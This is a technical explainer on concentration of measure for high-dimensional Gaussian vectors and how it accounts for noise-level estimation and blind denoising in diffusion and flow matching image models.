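# Concentration of measure in high dimensions and what it explains about generative models

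## Lengths and angles of random vectors in many dimensions

Concentration of measure is a family of results in probability theory about quantities that depend on many independent sources of chance. When such a quantity does not depend too strongly on any one source, it is nearly the same every time. The share of heads in ten thousand coin flips is a familiar example. The results also apply to geometry. If the coordinates of a point are a long list of independent random numbers, the point's distance from the origin hardly varies from one draw to the next, and its direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction picked beforehand.

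Generative models routinely work with such lists. A diffusion model, a common type of image and video generator, starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture remains. The noise has one random number for every number in the picture. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, so its noise is a random vector in 3,072 dimensions. This count is called the ambient dimension and written d. Researchers have used the near-constant length and near-perpendicular direction of the noise to explain how some models work without being given the noise level of their input, why removing noise resembles projecting onto the data, how to choose the noise levels, and what these models cannot generate. Part of each explanation is mathematics that holds for any data, but the rest depends on assumptions about the data or the network that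 can be wrong.

### The length of a Gaussian vector

A standard Gaussian vector ε has d coordinates, each an independent draw from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. By Pythagoras, its squared length (or squared norm, written ‖ε‖²) is the sum of the squared coordinates:

‖ε‖² = ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_d²

Each squared coordinate has mean 1, because that is the coordinate's variance. The square has variance 2, because the fourth power of a standard Gaussian variable has mean 3, and 3 − 1² = 2. Means add, and so do the variances of independent terms, so the sum, which is the squared length, has mean d and variance 2d. For d = 3,072, it has mean 3,072 and standard deviation √6,144, or about 78.

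Because the length is the square root of the squared length, a change of δ in the squared length near d changes the length by about δ/(2√d). A typical change of √(2d) in the squared length therefore changes the length by √(2d)/(2√d) = 1/√2, or about 0.71, which does not depend on d. A Gaussian vector has length 55.4 ± 0.7 in 3,072 dimensions and 175.3 ± 0.7 in ten times as many (the ± here and later is one standard deviation). The absolute spread stays the same while the length grows, so the relative spread shrinks as 1/√d.

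Multiplying the vector by a noise level σ multiplies its length by σ. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the central limit theorem and the same square-root step, and finds that the length of noise at level σ is approximately normal, with mean σ√d and variance σ²/2. Lengths within three standard deviations of the mean run from σ√d − 3σ/√2 to σ√d + 3σ/√2, or from 53.3 to 57.5 when σ = 1 and d = 3,072. Vectors with these lengths form a thin region around the sphere of radius σ√d, called the shell.

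Strictly, √d is the square root of the mean squared length, and the mean length is slightly smaller. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) gives the mean length as about √d − 1/(4√d). At d = 3,072 the difference is only 0.0045, which is negligible. It is noticeable at d = 3, where the mean length is 1.60 and √3 is about 1.73.

A standard deviation leaves open how often something far out turns up. Laurent and Massart, who were working on the estimation of quadratic functionals, proved a pair of inequalities that settle this for the squared length. For any x > 0,

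P(‖ε‖² ≥ d + 2√(dx) + 2x) ≤ e^(−x)  and  P(‖ε‖² ≤ d − 2√(dx)) ≤ e^(−x).

With x = 10 and d = 3,072, the two thresholds are about 3,442 and 2,721, with square roots 58.7 and 52.2. Each inequality fails with probability at most 0.000045, so fewer than one vector in ten thousand has a length outside the range 52.2 to 58.7. The normal approximation puts the fraction nearer four in a million, so the inequalities are loose, but they hold exactly at every d. In three dimensions, the same x is nearly useless because the lower threshold is negative and the upper one only shows that lengths above 5.8 are rare.

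The shell also has a geometric explanation. The density of a standard Gaussian is highest at the origin and falls with distance r as e^(−r²/2), yet samples in high dimensions almost never land near the origin because the volume there is so small. The probability of landing in a thin layer at distance r is the density there times the layer's volume, which grows as r^(d−1). The product r^(d−1)·e^(−r²/2) peaks where (d − 1)/r = r, at r = √(d − 1), or about 55.4 for d = 3,072.

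The peak is very sharp. In a thin layer at radius 50, about 10% further in, the density is higher by a factor of roughly e^285, but the volume is smaller by a factor of roughly e^316. That layer therefore holds about 16 trillion times less probability than an equally thin layer at the peak. In three dimensions, a layer 10% inside the peak holds 98% as much probability as one at the peak, so the probability is not concentrated in a thin shell.

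A high-dimensional Gaussian vector is unlikely to fall close to any given point, not just the origin. An exercise in the current standard textbook, Vershynin's *High-Dimensional Probability* (2025), bounds this chance for random vectors with independent coordinates. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the chance of landing within half the shell's radius of any point chosen in advance is below 10^(−257). *The Typical Set of a High-Dimensional Gaussian Distribution*, an explanatory web page on choosing noise for video generation, points out that a network that learns from Gaussian noise therefore gets almost no training examples from the interior, so its behaviour there is unpredictable.

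### Angles, subspaces and distances

Let u be a fixed vector of length 1. The component of ε along u is u₁ε₁ + … + u_dε_d. This is a sum of independent Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance u₁² + … + u_d² = 1. The component along u is therefore a standard normal number in any direction and any dimension.

The cosine of the angle between ε and u is the component of ε along u divided by the length of ε. The component is typically about 1 in size and the length is very close to √d, so the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. For d = 3,072 this is 0.018, which corresponds to an angle about one degree away from 90 degrees. The cosine falls outside the range from −0.1 to 0.1 about three times in a hundred million. The cosine shrinks as d grows because ε gets longer while the typical size of its component along u stays the same.

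Two independent random directions in d dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular when d is large. If we take one direction as the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the other unit vector. The squared coordinates of that vector add up to 1, and by symmetry all d of them have the same mean, so the squared cosine averages exactly 1/d. At most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but Vershynin shows that the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with d. The proof draws directions at random and counts the pairs that are too far from perpendicular. With d = 3,072, and "nearly" meaning a cosine below 0.2, the same method shows that there can be more than a hundred trillion such directions.

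Much of the study of diffusion models relies on knowing how much of ε lies inside a fixed flat subspace of k dimensions through the origin. A standard Gaussian has the same distribution after any rotation, so we can rotate the subspace until it consists of the first k coordinates. The part of ε inside it then has squared length ε₁² + … + ε_k², which has mean k, while the squared length of the whole vector has mean d. The share inside the subspace therefore averages k/d. For a 30-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional space, that is about 1% of the squared length of the noise (0.98%, give or take 0.25 percentage points). Shares of squared length are easy to confuse with shares of length. The part inside this subspace has length about 5.5, which is about √(k/d), or a tenth, of the length of the whole vector.

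If ε and ε′ are independent standard Gaussian vectors, each coordinate of ε − ε′ has variance 2, so the difference is a standard Gaussian vector scaled by √2. The distance between them is therefore about √(2d), or 78.4 ± 1.0 for d = 3,072. This matches the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose other two sides have length 55.4. In a large batch of noise vectors, all pairs are therefore about the same distance apart.

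The following table sets the ordinary space of three dimensions beside the space of small colour images.

| Quantity | Rule for large d | d = 3 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | √d | 1.60 ± 0.67 | 55.4 ± 0.7 |
| Spread relative to length | 1/√(2d) | 42% | 1.3% |
| Typical cosine with a fixed direction | 1/√d | 0.58 | 0.018 |
| Middle two thirds of angles | within about 1/√d radians of a right angle | 47° to 133° | 89° to 91° |
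| Share of squared length along one fixed line | 1/d | 33% | 0.03% |
| Distance between two independent vectors | √(2d) | 2.26 ± 0.95 | 78.4 ± 1.0 |

The absolute spread of the length is almost the same in both columns, so intuition from three dimensions is about right for the spread, but it is wrong for the other quantities.

In these results, "fixed" means chosen without looking at the noise. The results can fail for a direction or subspace chosen to suit the noise. For example, the direction of ε itself has a cosine of 1 with ε. Similarly, the subspace spanned by the 30 largest coordinates of ε holds about 8% of the squared length, eight times the share of a 30-dimensional subspace fixed in advance.

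Fresh noise is typically almost perpendicular to every one of a large set of fixed directions. With 50,000 directions, one for each image in a training set of that size, the largest cosine between the noise and any of them is still typically below 0.09. A single direction that depends on the noise can have a much larger cosine with it. A trained network's weights are independent of fresh noise, but the network computes its output from a noisy input, so the output depends on the noise, and any claim that the two are perpendicular needs a separate argument.

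### The general theorem

The length, the component along u and the length of the part inside a subspace are all instances of one theorem. A function f of a vector is *Lipschitz* with constant L if moving the vector by some distance never changes f by more than L times that distance. The length of a vector has L = 1, by the triangle inequality, and so do the other two. For any such f, and ε a standard Gaussian vector,

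P(|f(ε) − mean of f(ε)| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−t²/(2L²)).

*Tail bounds for matrix concentration* (Kothari and Tudose, 2025) proves this in about a page, and also proves that the variance of f(ε) is at most L². Neither bound depends on the dimension. Applied to the length, the variance bound gives a standard deviation of at most 1, only slightly looser than the 0.71 found by direct calculation.

Vershynin explains geometrically why this holds even for functions nobody has written down. He starts with a region that contains half the probability and thickens it by adding every point within distance t. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, among all regions with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat cut) gains the least probability from thickening. The half-space where the first coordinate is negative holds half the probability. Thickening it by 3 gives the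 region where the first coordinate is below 3, which holds 99.87%. Therefore *any* region that holds half the probability, however contorted, holds at least 99.87% after being thickened by 3, a small distance in a space where two typical points are 78 apart.

The proof of the theorem starts from the region where f is at or below its median. Every point within distance 3 of this region has f at most 3L above the median, and these points have total probability at least 99.87%. The same argument bounds how far f falls below the median. This gives concentration around the median rather than the mean, but the two differ by at most one standard deviation of f, which is at most L.

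Paul Lévy found this isoperimetric argument for functions on a sphere. In the 1970s, Vitali Milman recognised how general it was and turned it into a principle that mathematicians now apply to rotations, permutations, curved spaces and many other objects.

The theorem's bound weakens as L grows. For example, the function "100 times the first coordinate" is Lipschitz with L = 100, and it varies by about 100. A network that turns Gaussian noise into pictures is also a function of a Gaussian vector, so the theorem restricts what it can produce. The restriction is tighter when the network's Lipschitz constant is smaller.

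### When the results fail

Gaussian noise from a random number generator satisfies every condition above, but data usually do not. Even so, people fairly often extend an argument that is sound for the noise to images.

Dependence between coordinates can keep a random vector's length from concentrating, even when the coordinates are uncorrelated. Suppose we multiply a standard Gaussian vector by either 0.5 or 1.32, depending on a coin toss. Each coordinate still has mean 0 and variance 1, since 0.25 and 1.75 average to 1, and no two coordinates are correlated. But in 3,072 dimensions the length is near 27.7 half the time and near 73.3 the other half, and never near the usual √3,072 ≈ 55.4. The multiplier doesn't average out because it acts on all coordinates at once. The contrast of a photograph acts in much the same way. The usual result for angles can fail too. Vershynin has readers construct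 two *independent* random vectors, with uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance, that are equal 99% of the time. This is possible if each vector is nearly always zero and otherwise very long. Some vectors with dependent coordinates do have a stable length. For example, a random point on the sphere of radius √d has dependent coordinates, but its length is always √d.

Heavy tails break the length result even when the coordinates are independent. Vershynin's version allows non-Gaussian coordinates but requires their tails to fall off about as fast as a Gaussian's. If the coordinates instead follow a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance, the largest one supplies, on average, more than half of the squared length, however many coordinates there are, so averaging over them does not stabilize the length. For a Gaussian vector with d = 3,072, the largest coordinate supplies about 0.4%.

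The general theorem requires more of the coordinates' distribution than the length result does. It can fail if the Gaussian coordinates are replaced by coin flips, 0 or 1, even though these have no tails. Kothari and Tudose describe a counterexample due to Paata Ivanishvili in which f is the distance from a vector of flips to the nearest vector of flips with at most half its entries equal to 1. This f has L = 1, but it fluctuates on a scale that grows as the fourth root of d. Michel Talagrand proved that the dimension-free bound does hold for independent bounded coordinates if f is also convex, as lengths and components are but trained networks generally are not.

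Unequal variances are the most relevant failure in practice, because the calculation survives with a different number in place of d. Suppose a Gaussian vector has variances λ₁, …, λ_d along d perpendicular directions. Its squared length then has mean Σλᵢ and variance 2Σλᵢ². The tail bound of Laurent and Massart extends to this case, and Spokoiny (2023) states the condition for it to be of use: the squared length concentrates around the sum of the variances provided that the sum is large enough. Large has to mean large compared with the biggest single variance, and that suggests the ratio

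r = (λ₁ + … + λ_d) / (largest λᵢ),

which Vershynin calls the *effective rank*. It lies between 1 and d, and it equals d only when all the variances are equal. Since Σλᵢ² is at most the largest λᵢ times Σλᵢ, the relative spread of the squared length is at most √(2/r), where equal variances gave √(2/d).

An example shows how much this matters. Keep d = 3,072, but give 30 directions a variance of 100 and the other 3,042 a variance of 0.01. The variances sum to 3,030, so the root-mean-square length is about 55, much as before. The effective rank is 30.3. The length now has a standard deviation of about 7 instead of 0.7, and two independent draws have a typical cosine of about 0.18 instead of 0.018. In every respect that counts here, this is a 30-dimensional distribution that happens to have 3,072 coordinates. Vershynin remarks that real data often look like this, with a few large variances and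 many small ones that analysts treat as noise. (The effective rank also goes by the name "intrinsic dimension" in some of the literature. In work on diffusion models that phrase usually means something else, the number of directions in which the data can vary at all.)

### Noise in diffusion and flow matching models

In *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) describe the scheme common to diffusion models. A fixed forward process gradually turns data into noise, and the model learns a reverse process that passes through the same intermediate distributions. In the simplest version, the forward process takes a clean image x and adds Gaussian noise of level σ to every coordinate, giving z = x + σε. The image is still recognisable when σ is small but not when it is large.

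A *denoiser* is a function, in practice a neural network, that takes the noisy z and returns an estimate of the clean x. To train one, researchers repeatedly draw an image and some noise, combine them to form z, and adjust the network to reduce the squared error of its estimate. The estimate with the smallest average squared error, D(z), is the average of all the clean images that could have led to z, each weighted by how probable it is given z. D(z) is sharp when the noise is weak and blurry when the noise is strong, because strong noise makes many images compatible with z.

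The same D(z) yields the *score*, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, which points in the direction where noisy data become more probable most quickly. The density of z is an average of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each clean image x. The gradient of a bump is the bump itself times (x − z)/σ². Averaging over the images and dividing by the density leaves

score at z = (D(z) − z)/σ².

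So the score is an arrow from the noisy point towards the best estimate of the clean one, and learning to remove noise amounts to learning the score. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) traces the idea to Aapo Hyvärinen, who showed how to fit a model by matching scores, and to Pascal Vincent, who connected this to denoising. To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise at a high σ and follows the arrows in small steps while lowering σ towards zero.

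*Flow matching* is a closely related method that mixes image and noise instead of adding them. It uses z = (1 − t)x + tε, where the noise fraction t runs from 0 (clean data) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to predict the *velocity* ε − x, the direction in which z moves as t increases. It receives only z and t, and many pairs of image and noise can produce the same z, so the best prediction is the average velocity over those pairs. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) proves this. Because ε − x equals (z − x)/t, the average velocity is (z − D(z))/t, where D(z) is again the average clean image given z. *Flow-Direct* (2026) derives the same formula with time running in the opposite direction. A flow matching model is therefore a denoiser whose output is expressed as a velocity, and it generates images by following that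 velocity backwards from t = 1 to t = 0.

Everything so far holds for any data, but most of the interesting explanations also depend on the *manifold hypothesis*, the assumption that real data lie on or near a curved surface of low dimension k inside the d-dimensional space. The motivation is that almost all settings of 3,072 colour values look like static, while the ways one natural picture can gradually change into another (lighting, pose, position) seem few by comparison. If the hypothesis holds with k = 30, then around any clean image there are 30 directions that lead to other plausible images and 3,042 that lead only to static, and 99% of the noise's squared length lies in the second group. The number of directions in that group, d − k, is the residual dimension. *The Geometry of Noise* (2026) builds on this split and explicitly assumes low-dimensional data.

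The figure of 30 was chosen to illustrate the arithmetic and isn't a measurement of any dataset. The k/d rule applies to a flat subspace. A curved surface is approximately flat only over distances that are short compared with its radius of curvature, so the split is cleanest when the noise is weak.

*Geometric Regularity in Deterministic Sampling Dynamics of Diffusion-based Generative Models* (2025) relates the length of the noise to the length of the path a sampler follows. Given a noisy image z at noise level σ, a denoiser D implies an estimate of the noise, (z − D(z))/σ. If the data occupy few dimensions, the ideal denoiser removes nearly all the noise, so this estimate should have a length of about √d at every noise level. Each unit by which the sampler lowers σ then moves the image by about √d, and the whole path from the highest noise level, σ_max, to zero has a length of about σ_max·√d.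 In the paper's measurements on an actual network, the estimated noise keeps a length near √d for most of the process but shrinks noticeably as the noise level approaches zero, where the idealised calculation predicts no such change.

Experiments on image models usually report results as a *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID. To compute it, researchers pass a large set of generated images and a large set of real ones through Inception, an image classifier, and keep 2,048 numbers from a late layer of the classifier for each image. They then treat each set of numbers as if it were Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance matrix C, and calculate the distance between the two Gaussians:

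FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^(1/2)).

Lower scores are better, and a score of zero indicates that the means and covariances match. The formula uses only means and covariances, so two quite different sets of images can in principle score zero. The score also tends to be higher when researchers use fewer images, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the sample sizes match, and a difference of a few tenths may not mean much.

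## Estimating the noise level from one noisy sample

The length of a Gaussian noise vector hardly varies at a given noise level, so we can use it to estimate that level. Suppose z = σε is pure noise in d = 3,072 dimensions and σ is unknown. The length of z is close to σ√d, so ‖z‖/√d estimates σ. The relative error equals the relative spread of the length, 1/√(2d), or about 1.3%. If the length is 27.7, then σ is about 0.5, give or take 0.006. One vector is enough because it contains 3,072 independent draws from the same bell curve.

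Estimating the noise level from one sample matters for *blind models*, which are denoising or flow models whose network does not receive the noise level as an input. The right output depends on the noise level, so a blind network can do well only if the noise level can be estimated from its input. But that input contains an image as well as noise.

### Why the total length is not enough

With an image x under the noise, the squared length has three terms:

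‖x + σε‖² = ‖x‖² + 2σ(x·ε) + σ²‖ε‖².

If pixel values lie between −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 around zero, and the noise has σ = 0.1, the first term is 3,072 × 0.25 = 768. The last term is about 31, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The cross term has mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 × 0.1 × 27.7, or about 5.5. The cross term is small because the noise is nearly perpendicular to the image. It would be about 307 if the two pointed the same way.

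The noise raises the squared length from about 768 to about 799, which would be easy to detect if every clean image had a squared length of 768. But a clean image with a pixel standard deviation of 0.51 rather than 0.50 also has a squared length of 799. A 2% increase in contrast therefore changes the squared length as much as the noise does, and photographs differ in contrast by much more than that. Subtracting the dataset's average ‖x‖² doesn't help, because the variation around the average hides the noise.

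The problem disappears at high noise levels. With σ = 10, the noise contributes about 307,000, give or take 7,800, and the image's 768 is much smaller than that fluctuation. The total length therefore gives a good estimate of the noise level when a sampler starts from strong noise, but a bad one later, when the picture has mostly emerged.

### Measuring where there is no image

The remedy is to measure the noise only in directions that contain no image. If the images lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace, the part of z perpendicular to it is pure noise in d − k dimensions. The length r of that part is the distance from z to the subspace, and r/√(d − k) estimates σ.

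*The Geometry of Noise* obtains this estimator by maximum likelihood, treating all points of the subspace as equally plausible images. Averaging over them leaves a likelihood for σ proportional to σ^(−(d−k))·e^(−r²/(2σ²)), which peaks at σ² = r²/(d − k). The divisor is d − k because each image direction uses up one of the d draws, just as estimating a mean uses up one of n draws and leaves a divisor of n − 1. The sharpness of the peak (the Fisher information, 2(d − k)/σ²) gives a relative error of 1/√(2(d − k)). This error is still about 1.3% for k = 30, and it does not depend on the image's contrast or the noise level.

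Image-processing researchers were using versions of this idea long before blind diffusion models. They usually worked with small patches, because one photograph supplies thousands of overlapping patches and no other images are needed. The eigenvalues of the patches' covariance matrix are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions, and white noise adds σ² to each. If texture varies along only some of these directions, the smallest eigenvalues are close to σ². Colom and Buades (2016), in *Analysis and Extension of the PCA Method*, study a method of this kind by Pyatykh, Hesser and Zheng, which also searches for the patches with the lowest variance. *An Image Noise Level Estimation Based on Tensor T-Product* (2025) still uses the smallest eigenvalue, computed from patches with weak texture.

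*Sparse Equisigned PCA* (2019) describes another approach, which uses the finest-scale wavelet coefficients. These respond to changes between neighbouring pixels, where most pictures have little signal. Their median absolute deviation then gives an estimate of σ that a few sharp edges barely affect.

Fine texture that looks like noise is a problem for all of these methods. *Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image Using Correlations Between Textures* (2019) notes that subtracting a blurred copy of the image often gives too high an estimate, because texture survives the subtraction. Eigenvalue methods can give too low an estimate, since the smallest of several fluctuating eigenvalues is likely to have come out low by chance.

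### The variance clock

In *What Time Is It?*, Helbling, Gutierrez Hernandez and colleagues (2026) allow for the image to have a small component in every direction. They work with flow matching, where z = (1 − t)x + tε. Dividing z by 1 − t gives x + σε with σ = t/(1 − t), so finding t amounts to finding σ.

Their *spiked covariance model* assumes that the data are Gaussian, with sizeable variances in k directions (the spikes) and the same small variance s² in each of the other d − k. In a residual direction, z is the sum of an independent noise term with variance t² and a data term with variance (1 − t)²s². Its variance is therefore

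v(t) = t² + (1 − t)²s².

Helbling and colleagues call this function the variance clock. To read it from a single z, they take the part z⊥ in the residual directions and average its squared coordinates, which gives v̂ = ‖z⊥‖²/(d − k). Setting v(t) = v̂ gives a quadratic equation in t, with the solution

t̂ = (s² + √((1 + s²)v̂ − s²)) / (1 + s²).

When s = 0, this is just √v̂, the distance to the subspace divided by √(d − k).

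The estimate v̂ has a relative spread of √(2/(d − k)). Dividing its absolute spread by the slope of the clock, v′(t) = 2t − 2(1 − t)s², converts it into an error in t:

standard error of t̂ ≈ v(t)·√(2/(d − k)) / v′(t).

The error shrinks as 1/√(d − k). For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs, Helbling and colleagues report s² = 0.0064 with 2,973 residual directions. At t = 0.5 the formula gives an error of about 0.0066.

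The formula breaks down at t* = s²/(1 + s²), where the slope is zero. As t falls towards t*, the variance falls because there is less noise. Below t*, the variance rises again because the image's contribution grows faster than the noise's contribution shrinks. Two values of t at equal distances on either side of t* therefore give the same variance. The estimator returns the larger one, so below t* its estimate is too high by 2(t* − t), which is 2t* for a clean image (t = 0).

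This hardly matters for CIFAR-10, where t* is about 0.006, but it matters more for CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, two collections of face photographs. The data points for these two are latents, the 4,096 numbers into which an autoencoder compresses each 256 by 256 image. Variance is spread more evenly across directions in latents than in pixels, so s² is higher, at 0.108 for CelebA-HQ and 0.118 for FFHQ, and t* is about 0.10 and 0.11 respectively. As predicted, the measured error on both datasets starts to rise near t* and reaches about 0.2 at the clean end.

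To test the estimator, Helbling and colleagues first drew data from the spiked model, with k = 10 and d between 20 and 1,000. The measured and predicted errors were nearly identical. They then mixed noise into real images and latents, 20,000 times per dataset, with t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The mean absolute error was 0.006 on CIFAR-10, 0.018 on CelebA-HQ and 0.021 on FFHQ, and the distribution of errors closely followed the Gaussian prediction, although the data are not Gaussian. On the two face datasets, the ambiguity below t* could account for up to half of the mean error, since it contributes about t*².

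The paper is inconsistent about k. It sets k to the number of principal components (the directions of greatest variance) that hold 95% of the variance, but it gives this number as both 217 and 99 for CIFAR-10, and as both 2,581 and 1,900 for FFHQ. The smaller numbers probably correspond to a 90% threshold, since for CIFAR-10 a variance of 0.0064 in each of the remaining 2,973 directions adds up to 19, about a tenth of the total variance when pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they do in this test. The choice of k is unimportant for CIFAR-10, because d − k is near 3,000 either way. The pixel scale matters more, because on a scale from −1 to 1, s² would be four times as large and t* would rise from 0.006 to about 0.025.

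If the residual variances differ but the data are still Gaussian, (Σvᵢ)²/Σvᵢ² replaces d − k, where the vᵢ are the variances of z in the residual directions. Helbling and colleagues call this an effective rank, but Vershynin uses that term for a different ratio, the sum of the variances divided by the largest one.

A harder problem is that s² is an average over images, and some images have much more fine texture than others. For a CIFAR-10 image with twice the average residual variance, the estimator is accurate at t = 0.5, where it returns 0.502, but at t = 0.05 it returns 0.094. The original problem remains, because images still differ in how much they add to the measured length, but measuring only the residual directions confines it to much lower noise levels.

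### Which dimension counts

Fifteen months before Helbling's paper, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?*, had given a simpler formula. Their Statement 1 assumes that the dataset consists of a single image x and that t is uniform between 0 and 1. Given a z made with noise fraction t, the remaining uncertainty about t then has variance of about

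t²/(2d),

provided that t and 1 − t are both much larger than 1/d. For d = 3,072 and t = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.0064.

Sun and colleagues remove the image by subtraction. They sort the pixels of x by brightness, pair neighbours in that order, and subtract within each pair. Since pixel values run only from −1 to 1, the squared differences for the image add up to at most 4, however many pixels there are. Those for the noise add up to about d. What remains of z is therefore almost pure noise, and t can be estimated from its length. Sun and colleagues offer this as an intuitive explanation rather than a proof, and the arithmetic is loose, because pairing leaves only d/2 numbers, which would give a variance of t²/d. But x is known here, so one can use all d coordinates, which does give t²/(2d).

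A check of the formula treated the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as the only possible images and calculated the probability of each t given z. At t = 0.5, the variance of t given z was 0.000037, compared with a prediction of 0.000041. It was also about a tenth lower than predicted at t = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The formula probably overestimates the variance because it includes only the evidence from the noise, while the faintness of a known image is also evidence about t. Including this evidence changes the formula to t²/((2 + m)d), where m is the mean squared pixel value, about 0.256. The new formula agrees with all four measurements to within 3%.

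Sun's formula is the k = 0 case of the variance clock. With s = 0, the clock's error has variance t²/(2(d − k)), and a set of isolated points has no directions in which to vary, so k = 0 and the variance is t²/(2d). The check on CIFAR-10 could not have distinguished the two formulas, because at most noise levels it is obvious which of the 50,000 training images is underneath, and everything else must be noise. If images between and around the training images are also possible, a displacement along one of the k data directions may be noise or a different image. Those directions then provide little information about t unless one knows in advance how far images tend to vary along them.

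The distinction hardly matters when k is 30. If k were 3,042, only 30 directions would be left to measure the noise, and the relative error would be about 13%, ten times the error calculated from d alone. *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* (Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with a mixture of two Gaussians in a two-dimensional subspace. When the whole space also has two dimensions, the maximum-likelihood estimates of σ scatter widely, even though they are calculated from the exact data distribution. The estimates cluster around the true value when the space has many more dimensions. The paper's theorems also assume that the data have few dimensions compared with the space.

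The number d − k is not a strict limit on the information z carries about the noise level. In the spiked model, the variances along the data directions also change with t, so an observer who knew them could use them to improve the estimate. Helbling and colleagues leave statistics that combine both kinds of evidence to future work.

Neural networks learn to estimate the noise level without an explicit projection. Sun and colleagues trained a predictor with two convolutional layers and at most 30,000 parameters, and its mean error in t was about 0.01. Kadkhodaie and colleagues used four convolutional layers on 80 by 80 photographs, and their network recovered σ almost perfectly, even somewhat outside its training range. Sun's network processes small neighbourhoods and then averages over the image, so it is presumably closer to the old patch methods than to a projection based on whole images.

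A blind denoiser D also provides an estimate of the noise level, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues compute from the part it removes from z as ‖D(z) − z‖/√d. For data in a flat subspace, an ideal denoiser removes all the noise in the residual directions and, if the data are spread widely enough, little else. The estimate is then √(1 − k/d) times the true noise level, which is half a percent too low for k = 30. These results don't show how a large generative network estimates the noise level internally, which Helbling and colleagues say is still an open question.

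### What hiding the noise level costs in training

If z nearly determines t, then hiding t from the network should cost little. Helbling and colleagues compare this cost with an error that every flow matching model has. During training the network f sees z and tries to predict the velocity u = ε − x. Its mean squared error is exactly the sum of three terms:

- The *learnable error* is the mean squared distance between f(z) and the average velocity given z. A perfect blind network would reduce it to zero.
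- The *coupling variance* is the variance of u that remains when both z and t are known, because different pairs of image and noise can produce the same z at the same t. A network that receives t faces this error too.
- The *time-blindness gap* is the variance, given z, of the best prediction that uses t. It is the cost of hiding t.

The split follows from applying the law of total variance twice, conditioning first on z and then on both z and t. It holds for any data and any way of pairing images with noise.

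For the spiked model with random pairing, Helbling and colleagues prove that the gap divided by the coupling variance is at most of order 1/(d − k). A blind network could estimate t with the clock and then use the best velocity for that t. The resulting squared error is at most of order ‖z‖² times the squared error in t, or d × 1/(d − k). This also bounds the true gap, because the best blind prediction is at least as good as this one. The coupling variance grows in proportion to d, so dividing the bound by it cancels d and leaves 1/(d − k).

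The theorem applies to a range of t that excludes 0, 1 and the neighbourhood of t*, and it requires s² to stay above zero as d grows. The coupling variance in a residual direction is s²/v(t), so without residual data variance, only the k data directions contribute. The total gap is then about 0.5, and the ratio stops falling as d increases, though it can still be small. With k = 30 and a data variance of 1 in each data direction, the coupling variance averages about 47, and the ratio is about 1%.

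Numerical calculations in the spiked model show the same dependence on dimension. With k fixed at 64, the gap falls from about 2 to below 0.5 as d rises to 1,024. Raising k while d stays at 1,024 increases all three terms, and the gap grows fastest, which a theory based on d alone would not predict.

The comparison suggests that better pairing should reduce the loss more than supplying t does. To test this, Helbling and colleagues trained four models on each dataset, with or without t, and with random or matched pairs. Matching uses *mini-batch optimal transport*, which assigns noise vectors to images within each training batch so that the total movement between them is as small as possible. Fewer conflicting pairs then lead to the same z. The table gives the final loss per coordinate and the FID, and lower is better for both.

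| Model and pairing | CIFAR-10 loss | CIFAR-10 FID | CelebA-HQ loss | CelebA-HQ FID | FFHQ loss | FFHQ FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given t, random | 0.170 | 5.40 | 0.597 | 11.35 | 0.671 | 30.15 |
| Given t, matched | 0.145 | 5.35 | 0.559 | 11.10 | 0.634 | 29.34 |
| Blind, random | 0.171 | 5.31 | 0.611 | 9.93 | 0.675 | 29.35 |
| Blind, matched | 0.146 | 5.22 | 0.567 | 10.31 | 0.637 | 29.10 |

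The losses mostly agree with the prediction. On CIFAR-10, matching lowers the loss by 0.025 with or without t, while hiding t raises it by only 0.001. On FFHQ, matching has about ten times the effect of hiding t. The difference is less clear on CelebA-HQ, where matching lowers the loss by 0.038 to 0.044 and hiding t raises it by 0.008 to 0.014. Part of that rise may come from noise levels near and below t*, which the theorem doesn't cover. Part may also be learnable error, since real networks are imperfect and one that isn't given t may be harder to train.

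Hiding t improved the FID score in all six comparisons, by up to 1.42, although it raised the loss each time. Matching improved the score in five, but on CelebA-HQ it worsened the blind model's score from 9.93 to 10.31, contrary to the paper's statement that matching helped on every dataset with and without t. Many of these differences are only a few tenths and may be due to chance, since there was only one model per setting. Still, the scores give no evidence that pairing matters more for image quality than the presence of t. The losses of matched and random models are also not directly comparable, because each model was tested with its own kind of pairing and matching makes the velocities easier to predict.

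## Diffusion models that are not told the noise level

A blind network receives only the noisy image z, without its noise level. Since training minimises squared error, its best output for a given z is the average of all the targets that could go with it. Grouping those targets by noise fraction gives

f(z) = ∫ f(z, t) · p(t | z) dt,

where f(z, t) is the best output of a network that does receive t, and p(t | z) is the probability of t given z. So a blind network learns the average of the noise-aware answers, weighted by how plausible each noise level is. The weights depend on z and on how often each noise level occurs in training.

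When only noise fractions between 0.49 and 0.51 are plausible, the average is close to every answer in it, because those answers are nearly identical. But if z could equally well have t = 0.1 or t = 0.9, the average may be a poor answer for both.

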